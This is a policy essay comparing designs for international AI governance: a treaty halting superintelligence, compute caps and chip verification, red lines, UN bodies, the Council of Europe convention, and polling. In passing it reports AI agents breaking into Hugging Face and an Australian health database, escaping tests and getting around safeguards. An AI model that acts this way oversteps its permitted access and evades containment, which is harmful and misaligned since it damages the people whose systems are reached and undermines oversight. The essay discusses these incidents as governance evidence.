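The strictest design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at all mental tasks, would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it soon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), similarly borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

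The draft treaty would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need permission and monitoring. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. Cheating on small clusters would be slow, because 16 such chips running at half their theoretical speed would take about four years to complete a 10²⁴ run.

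All countries could join, but the United States and China would initially make up the governing council, and each would have a veto. Countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips. A country caught working towards superintelligence would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. Members could then choose other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work, and these seem to include force.

Scher and colleagues want a worldwide halt because a partial one would soon fail. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause by the two countries might gain a couple of years. A worldwide halt could last decades. One precedent they cite is the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which governments agreed to before the weapons had spread. But armies gave up little by accepting that ban, whereas the American and Chinese governments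 both see AI as central to their power.

The treaty would protect everyone, including people in countries that refused to join, but mainly from models that have not yet been trained, because people could keep using existing ones. Scher and colleagues warned in 2025 that if an existing model could cause a catastrophe, governments would also have to control how people ran it, which would be more intrusive. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 didn't cause a catastrophe, but they show that existing models can do serious damage without further training.

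### The verification problem

Nuclear inspectors count physical material and aim to detect the loss of about 8 kilograms of plutonium, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. The closest equivalent in AI is computing power. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls it one of the most promising things to verify, because developers need a lot of it to build frontier models, and inspectors can track the chips or build controls into them.

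*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a system in which companies would document every transfer of chips and components, while inspectors visited the factories, installed cameras and interviewed employees. Members could also require an international licence for sales to certain countries. These measures would not stop a country that collected its chips lawfully and then left the agreement, as North Korea left the NPT.

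Even when inspectors know where chips are, they still have to find out whether a data centre is using them to train a new model or run an old one, without learning the owner's secrets. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will eventually do this. Until then, they think inspectors would need continuous physical access.

Better algorithms make these limits less effective every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Developers could then train it without permission, in about two weeks on 16 unmonitored chips.

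For this reason the draft treaty would also restrict research on more capable AI. Research is harder to inspect than chips, so inspectors would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But a few of them could share an important idea in a conversation.

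A finished AI model is even harder to contain because, unlike plutonium, it can be copied by anyone who has its files. By the time inspectors found an illegal model, copies could be in a dozen countries.

Violations of the ozone treaty left evidence in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Measurements in South Korea and Japan later traced 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. A secret training run leaves nothing similar for a neighbouring country to sample, although a large data centre's heat and electricity use may reveal it. Airlines can't hide a crash, but the victims of an AI agent's break-in may not notice it, as Anthropic's cases showed.

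Inspectors who count chips also learn little about how a model behaves. They could confirm that a company in country A had stayed below every threshold and still not know whether its agent would break into a clinic's computers in country D. To find out, someone has to test the model, and some tests require access to its inner workings. Governments are least likely to give foreigners that access when the system is military.

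### Red lines and the 2026 deadline

In September 2025, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 to ban particular uses of AI, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Such bans would not require inspectors to find every chip. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Possible red lines include letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, killing people with weapons that lack meaningful human control, and releasing hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. The campaign leaves the final list to scientists and diplomats.

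*Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* (Jackson, 2025) describes a campaign for a binding treaty. Countries would draft prohibitions, scientists would publish standards for checking compliance, international forums would endorse them, and the treaty would follow. The campaign does not settle what would happen to a violator. Jackson notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk had backed earlier, non-binding statements but did not sign this call.

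Governments are about to miss the deadline for agreeing on red lines for AI. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) organised the discussion into areas such as loss of control, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and human rights. But in September 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still asking for agreed red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026).

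Later that month, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Their statement refers to AI systems that had recently got around safeguards in tests (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). On November 23, Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). A framework that took the full year would arrive nearly a year after the campaign's deadline and might contain no prohibitions.

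An agreed prohibition may also change little. The campaign points out that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, have accepted a ban on using AI for mass surveillance. The text is not binding, and China, a member, exports surveillance systems. Governments accept red lines most easily when they have little to give up. The United States and China have agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, but countries at the weapons talks in Geneva could not even agree to negotiate a broader ban.

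### One body or many

Kerry and colleagues consider a single global authority premature. They prefer a network in which national regulators, standards bodies, safety institutes and international organisations share the work. Countries would join the groups that suited them. Regulators would check companies in their own territory and share what they learned, and violators would face only national penalties. People in a country with a weak regulator would benefit mainly from the information others shared and from safer products.

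The precedent is the internet, which has no central governing body. A loose set of organisations writes the technical rules that keep it working, and if one effort fails, another may succeed. Kerry and colleagues concede that engineers had to add security and privacy later. The comparison is most convincing for technical standards, since every network operator wants messages to arrive, while an AI developer may gain from weak safety rules.

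*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, argues that countries struggle to control AI risks through separate rules and proposes a system centred on the United Nations. China has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The heads of the main American AI companies favour a US-led body, so the disagreement over structure is partly about who would lead.

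The most extensive evidence for plural arrangements comes from *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), a Cambridge study of 327 official documents from 2015 to 2024: 99 from the African Union, 85 from the Southeast Asian group ASEAN, 72 from the Asia-Pacific forum APEC and 71 from the G20. The researchers used a language model to help sort the texts by subject, but checked the quotations and developed the themes themselves. All four groups gave priority to the same ten themes, though they used different methods. To reduce bias in AI, for example, APEC lets companies try out systems under supervision, while the African Union promotes datasets that represent Africans. Turobov and colleagues call this "functional equivalence" and conclude that countries can cooperate without identical laws.

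The documents show what governments said they would do, and the study doesn't measure whether the different methods reduced bias equally well. The ten themes include education, gender equality and climate policy, but not loss of control, weapons or cross-border compensation. The study is therefore good evidence that very different countries can work together on AI, but it provides only weak evidence that they would protect each other from AI's most serious harms.

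Schwab and colleagues found less reason for hope among the 20 middle powers they studied. Almost all regulate the same subjects, but they differ on nearly everything else. Of the 17 that define which general-purpose models their rules cover, only the EU and South Korea combine a property of the model itself with a numerical threshold. Most of the others would have to rewrite their definitions before anyone could certify them against a limit such as 10²⁴ operations.

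Aviation combines the two approaches. ICAO sets minimum standards for everyone, national regulators apply them, and the FAA separately checks other countries. AI governance could work similarly for products that pass through a regulated market. A network of national regulators is much weaker against open-weight models, because it can't stop the least careful country from hosting a developer that publishes a dangerous one. Preventing that requires at least one rule that binds every country with a capable developer.

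### Feasibility, power and lost benefits

The most obvious objection to a binding treaty is that the United States won't join. President Trump told the UN in September 2026 that his government would not accept any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building, as arms control often has. Trager and colleagues would let a small group of countries begin.

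Starting small is sensible, but it helps only if the later steps follow. A group without the United States or China would have little to regulate. Opinions can change quickly after an accident, though, as they did in California after the 2026 break-ins.

A powerful body might also abuse its power. Researchers and companies everywhere would have to obey limits set by two governments, only one of which holds competitive national elections. The draft treaty would require the council to approve surprise inspections by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own data centres. Each could still watch the other with satellites and spies, but a small country would have no veto and no satellites.

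Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous. They estimate that if a company built a superintelligence it could control, between one and ten people might hold that power. Türk has warned that a handful of men already have almost unlimited power over AI. This risk is a good reason to prefer some public control to none, but it doesn't justify giving two countries a veto. The draft allows more countries to join the council, and people outside the United States and China would have good reason to insist on seats for their countries from the start.

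Restrictions would also delay useful inventions. If more capable AI would have found new medicines, a halt lasting decades could lead to deaths that those medicines would have prevented. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty gives up some benefits. They would limit the loss by keeping existing models available and exempting specialised systems such as self-driving cars, but nobody can measure the value of inventions that a ban prevents. Certification would sacrifice much less, because a licensed company could still train larger models.

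Poorer countries have a particular objection to a halt, because it would keep them behind in AI. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, delegates proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build AI on its own terms. Under the draft treaty, a regional pool would almost certainly exceed 16 chips and need monitoring, and it could never train a model to rival those that American and Chinese companies already have. The ozone treaty offers a partial answer, because its richer members paid poorer ones to comply. An AI treaty could similarly guarantee poorer countries access to existing models and pay for computing power within the limits.

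### What each design would miss

All five designs leave serious gaps, most often by not covering military AI. The table assumes that governments adopt each design as its supporters describe it.

| Design | Misalignment | Military AI | Criminal and terrorist use | Main harm left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries | Covers commercial developers, if the standards require tests for loss of control | Excludes systems built for armed forces | Makes developers and data centres check customers, but can't recall published models | Military AI |
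| Inspection agency | Covers large training runs, but reveals little about how a model behaves | Covers only sites that states agree to open | Slows the spread of new models and chips | Military AI |
| Red lines | Could ban dangerous behaviour such as self-copying, which is hard to test for | Could ban fully autonomous weapons, but probably not software that recommends targets | Police still have to find and arrest offenders | Criminal use from countries that don't enforce the bans |
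| Halt to superintelligence | Prevents more capable systems, but leaves existing agents in use | Limits new military models, but leaves existing targeting systems in use | Leaves existing open-weight models in circulation | Harm of all three kinds from existing models |
| Network of regulators | Spreads test results and warnings, but careless countries can ignore them | Depends on separate agreement between the United States and China | Helps authorities share information, but can't stop an open-weight release | Military AI |

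## How existing international AI bodies have performed, and what governments and publics support

No government has yet put any of these five designs fully into effect. The existing international AI bodies study, discuss or test AI, and none can order a developer to do anything. They are also very new, so their record is better evidence of what governments have been willing to create than of what a stronger body could achieve.

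### The countries outside the room

In September 2024, a UN advisory body checked which countries had taken part in seven leading AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the OECD's AI principles and the declaration from the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) repeats the body's best-known finding, that 118 of the UN's 193 members, mostly in the Global South, had taken part in none. Those 118 included 48 of Africa's 54 countries. Only the G7 countries had taken part in all seven.

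The 118 countries outside the seven initiatives had no part in writing the principles that later laws and company policies drew on. Joining would have given them little they could enforce, however, because most of the initiatives produced voluntary principles.

The UN has since given every member a forum to discuss AI governance. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The first Dialogue met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. According to a UN News report carried by allAfrica (2026), António Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries, about two-thirds, had never joined any discussion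 on AI before. He probably meant talks devoted to governing AI, since nearly every government had already accepted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics.

Countries need money and experts to attend international meetings and to act on what they learn there. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams, while low-income countries have six (Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026)). A health minister from country D could now raise a complaint about a rogue agent with every other country, but might have nobody at home who could detect one.

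### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel must summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits each year but may not prescribe policy. It has no right to inspect a company's models or records.

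Besides its yearly summary, the panel publishes short briefs. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), one in September 2026 covered the Hugging Face breach, a few weeks after OpenAI's own account. The panel could give governments a more independent summary than OpenAI's, which matters to countries without their own AI experts, but it could not force the company to reveal which countries its agents had reached. A November brief recommended that countries test AI systems in their own languages, because models are often less capable and less safe in languages other than English.

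The closest precedent for the AI panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which governments created in 1988. Its first report, in 1990, helped lead to the UN climate treaty two years later. Yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have still risen by more than 60 per cent since then. A scientific panel can help governments agree on the facts, but it can't make them act. The AI panel also has to study a subject that changes faster, and companies hold much of the evidence it needs.

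The Dialogue produced an 18-page summary by its two chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, but no binding decisions. Child protection was a recurring theme. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes substantial agreement harder. The second Dialogue, in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027, is supposed to work towards common understandings on priority areas.

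Countries did not agree on the basis for AI rules. EJIL: Talk! compared their written statements and found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay grounded AI governance in human rights law. The joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did Japan's or Türkiye's. The most common theme was access to AI and the ability to govern it. Few statements discussed in any depth which forum should keep AI from threatening peace and security.

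Many governments abroad put access first, which is a problem for the simplest case against national governance, in which people abroad mainly want protection. These governments resemble the programmer in country D more than the patient. But a government can want both access and protection, and a country that can test and run AI itself can better protect its patients.

### A treaty with wide exemptions

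The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, wrote the first binding international treaty on AI. Eleven countries outside the Council helped negotiate it, including the United States, Japan and Mexico, but not China. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed on the first day. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025.

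Signing the Council of Europe's AI convention does not bind a country to carry it out. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council members. A year after it opened for signature, no signatory had ratified it. This slow start does not prove much, because the Council's Budapest Convention, which has been widely adopted, took almost three years to come into force.

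Parties to the AI convention must assess risks, provide remedies, and keep activities throughout an AI system's life consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention does not limit protection to citizens. But it builds on each country's existing human rights duties, so a patient abroad would face the same dispute over jurisdiction as under other human rights treaties.

Its exemptions remove much of what matters for cross-border harm:

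- National defence is outside the convention altogether.
- Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though these must still respect international law.
- Each party chooses how to deal with private companies. It may apply the convention's duties to them directly or take "other appropriate measures".

The convention's research exemption is narrower than the EU AI Act's. The convention exempts systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights. A test in which an agent escapes and takes people's private data would probably not be exempt. If the United States ratified the convention, victims abroad could therefore argue that the country had to regulate tests like OpenAI's.

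They would have no international body to hear the argument. The convention sets up a conference of its parties, which discusses problems and reviews reports, but it does not create a court, inspectors or a procedure for individual complaints. Parties also promise to share information on serious AI risks, including risks from research and private companies. That could help foreign governments that get no warning under California's law, although the promise applies only "as appropriate".

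### The institutes' network

National AI safety institutes have had a clearer effect on companies, mostly by working with them directly. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU formed an international network of institutes. China was not a member, and Kenya was the only African member. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

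The network's members exchange methods and run joint tests, including the multilingual exercise on agents. The network cannot demand access to a model or delay a model's release. Institutes usually rely on companies to grant access voluntarily, so a developer with something to hide can refuse unless its own government has the power to require it.

Cooperation can still make products safer. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American institute had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a program that uses a computer on a person's behalf. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of the agent's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one working day. The fix protected users in every country where the product was on sale, including those without an institute.

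One national institute and one willing company were mainly responsible for this success. It is good evidence that outside testing works when a developer cooperates, and it supports the case for source regulation. It does not show that adding members to the network would produce the same result in China or with a company that refused testing.

### The US-China channel

Talks between the United States and China matter to other countries because these two countries develop the most capable AI models. Their governments met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks but issued no joint statement. In September 2026, after a summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. The Center on International Cooperation calls this a "narrow" deal.

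A quick way to report incidents could keep governments from mistaking an accident for an attack. If an American company's AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, Washington could explain what had happened before Beijing treated the intrusion as hostile. That would help people in other countries too, since a conflict between the United States and China would also affect them.

In a similar arrangement in 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would support hacking to steal trade secrets, and set up a hotline for cyber incidents. The security company FireEye later found far fewer break-ins by groups based in China, but the drop had begun about a year before the agreement. In 2018, American officials accused China of breaking its promise. The agreement may have helped for a while, but other pressures clearly contributed to the drop.

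Even a reliable channel would do little to help a hospital in D, because D is not part of it and two governments that want to calm each other down have no particular reason to warn a third.

| Body | Who belongs | What it can do | Output or known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly | Summarise evidence | Briefs on agents and on countries' ability to test AI |
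| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members; nearly 170 attended in 2026 | Discuss AI governance | An 18-page summary |
| Council of Europe convention | Signatories include the US, UK, EU, Canada and Japan | Bind countries that ratify, with exemptions for defence and security | No ratifications in its first year |
| Institutes' network | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | Share methods and test models jointly | Joint tests; separate work by members has led to repairs |
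| US-China dialogue and channel | Two countries | Exchange views and incident reports | Too recent to judge |

This record does not prove that international governance of AI must fail. The existing bodies have no inspectors, so their record cannot show whether inspections work. Weak institutions have also gained powers over time. Under the trade agreement of 1947, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling. Governments removed that veto when they created the World Trade Organization in 1995. But powerful countries can take such powers back. The United States refused to approve new judges for the organisation's appeals body, which stopped working in December 2019, and countries that lose a case can again delay the result by appealing.

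### What leaders said in the autumn of 2026

Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports that 128 of the 194 delegations that spoke in the September 2026 debate raised AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. More of them spoke about AI than about climate change or human rights.

On September 23, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of advanced AI, including loss of control. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. This incident is stronger evidence of cross-border harm than the allegations in California's lawsuit, because the Australian government confirmed it. At the Council meeting, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According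 to the Center on International Cooperation, China's response took the opposite position.

Norway and Finland led a call for control of frontier AI that 21 national leaders had backed in September. By November 20, it had the support of 32 states and the European Commission, Global Issues reports. By the time of a UN summit in Barbados on November 23, 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders had backed a separate Paris Call for AI Security. In a video message to the summit, French President Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before entering a market.

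Macron's idea is a market-access rule shared between countries. It could be more effective than a declaration because a company would find it much harder to give up eighteen countries' markets than Barbados's alone. But while a government loses nothing by signing a call, closing its market to a popular AI model would anger its own companies and voters, and no country had yet done that under either text.

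### Bridgetown and the one-year deadline

The summit took place in Bridgetown, Barbados, on November 23. More than 250 delegates attended, according to Xinhua. The organisers had kept expectations low, planning no negotiated outcome and leaving military AI off the agenda. The final call to action was mostly a request for governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in the Global South.

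Guterres asked there for a risk framework within one year, with "independent and credible oversight", Grenada Chronicle's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026) reports. The framework would cover testing, safeguards, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models. He also wanted countries to learn from serious incidents and from near misses, which California's SB 53 leaves out.

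The framework would be much weaker than the word "oversight" suggests. Gill said before the summit that it was neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own safety systems. It would give governments that wanted good rules a model to copy, but any government could ignore it. The deadline is also weak because Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and his successor will have to persuade governments to meet it.

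Mia Mottley, prime minister of the host country, Barbados, agreed that an AI company should have to pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. She also wanted a "kill switch" so that her government could cut off a model in an emergency. "It has to be a condition of the sale," she said, according to allAfrica.

A kill switch would be valuable because it would let Barbados stop using a product that had gone wrong inside its own institutions, and a large enough group of buyers might get one. It would not stop an agent that attacked the bank from a laboratory in California, because Barbados would not have bought that agent. Compensation, Mottley's other demand, would be more useful in that case, but Barbados can't use a condition of sale to secure it from a company that sells nothing there.

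### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain hopes to bring the main AI powers into one agreement. On November 30 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office says the compact would cover subjects including human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

The G20 is a sensible choice in one way. Its members include the United States, China, India, the EU and the African Union, so it covers nearly all the leading developers and gives many African countries at least indirect representation. But small countries elsewhere, such as Barbados, have no seat, and the G20 normally acts by consensus. In 2025, when the United States boycotted the summit in South Africa, the other leaders issued a declaration without it. They could do the same with the compact, but an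 agreement on frontier AI without the United States would not cover most of the companies it was meant for.

The US government has preferred voluntary arrangements with American companies. In September, President Trump hosted technology executives who accepted a code of conduct on AI safety, according to the Grenada Chronicle. The code may benefit people abroad if the companies follow it.

### The vote of 79 to 57

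In late November a UN committee voted on a Russian draft resolution about AI governance. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), drawing on the UN's press release, reports 79 votes in favour, 57 against and 47 abstentions. Russian media reported 42 abstentions. The full General Assembly was due to consider the text in December.

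The draft was modest and would not have regulated any company. It affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI in development, dealt with support for the scientific panel and the Dialogue, and said that human rights must be respected throughout an AI system's life.

The opponents had different reasons. The United States said the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. That fits its wider suspicion of UN rules. It had opposed a resolution on military AI in 2025 because it feared "a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before countries had properly discussed it. Canada, which also spoke for Australia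 and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Britain said the result showed a lack of consensus.

Russia answered that the draft did not duplicate existing work. Its deputy representative, Dmitry Chumakov, said its supporters wanted a digital future not dictated by a few countries and corporations. Cuba wanted developing countries to have a real role in making the rules. Mexico voted yes but asked others to respect the mandates of the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because poor countries had no secure funding to participate meaningfully in the next Dialogue.

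Not all of the 57 oppose international oversight. Norway voted against the Russian draft although it had led the call for control of frontier AI, which the European Commission had also signed. The 79 do not all want strict rules either. Mills describes China as using the exclusion of so many countries from earlier initiatives to build support for UN-centred governance, while also offering open-source cooperation. Those offers appeal to governments that want access to AI.

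The vote shows that countries disagree about where to make decisions, even before they discuss what to decide. Where decisions are made affects who has influence. Supporters of the draft included Brazil, China, Egypt, India and Iran, according to the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva (2026). Those five have about 40 per cent of the world's people but only five of the UN's 193 votes. A body that weighted votes by population would give them far more influence, although not all five have fairly elected governments.

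### What people tell pollsters

Surveys find wide support for international AI rules. The largest recent one, *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne conducted it with the accounting firm KPMG. Seventy per cent of respondents thought AI needed regulation. Asked who should regulate it, 76 per cent expected international laws to play a part, and 69 per cent expected their government to.

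Respondents could support more than one kind of regulation, so these figures don't mean that most would choose international rules over national ones. The survey also described no drawbacks of either. Someone who favours an international law in general may feel differently about one that delays a useful product, eliminates jobs at home or lets foreign inspectors into a local company.

Trust in particular regulators varies much more. In early 2025, the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries how much they trusted their own country, the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. Its *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) draws on more than 28,000 interviews outside the United States, but none in China.

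| Regulator | Median share who trust it to regulate AI effectively |
|---|---|
| Own country | 55% |
| European Union | 53% |
| United States | 37% |
| China | 27% |

People therefore have the least trust in the two countries with the most power to regulate AI at its source. Americans were almost evenly divided about their own government, with 44 per cent trusting it and 47 per cent not. In India, 89 per cent trusted theirs. These answers probably reflect people's general opinion of each government more than knowledge of its AI rules. California's SB 53 had not yet passed when Pew did its interviews, and few people in Indonesia or Kenya are likely to have read the EU's AI Act.

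Low trust weakens the political case for relying on source regulation alone, even where the rules work. A patient in D may be safer because of an American test and still reasonably want someone other than Americans to confirm the result. The relatively high trust in the EU suggests that people can accept a foreign regulator, which would help a network of countries that rely on each other's checks.

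Neither survey asked whether a country's AI rules should also protect people outside it. Research on other subjects suggests that the answer would depend heavily on the question. Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2025), in *Majority Support for Global Redistributive and Climate Policies*, asked Americans and Europeans about a global carbon price that would fund equal payments to everyone on Earth. About three-quarters of the Europeans and just over half of the Americans supported it, although they were told that the typical person in their country would lose money. The researchers also used an indirect method, in which people say only how many policies on a list they support, and found no sign that respondents were exaggerating to look generous.

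Survey answers look very different when the question is about war. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a choice between a ground invasion of Iran that would kill 20,000 American soldiers and a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. About six in ten said they would approve of the strike even if it killed two million civilians. The scenario was extreme and imaginary, but it measured how people weigh foreigners' lives against those of their own soldiers, which general questions about AI rules don't.

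In the American poll, 79 per cent wanted humans to make the final decision on lethal force, but the question did not present any such conflict. Support might fall sharply if it added that an autonomous weapon would save American troops. Civilian AI seldom involves such a stark choice. A containment test that keeps an agent out of an Australian database also keeps it out of an American one, so American voters can support the test without weighing Australians' interests against their own.
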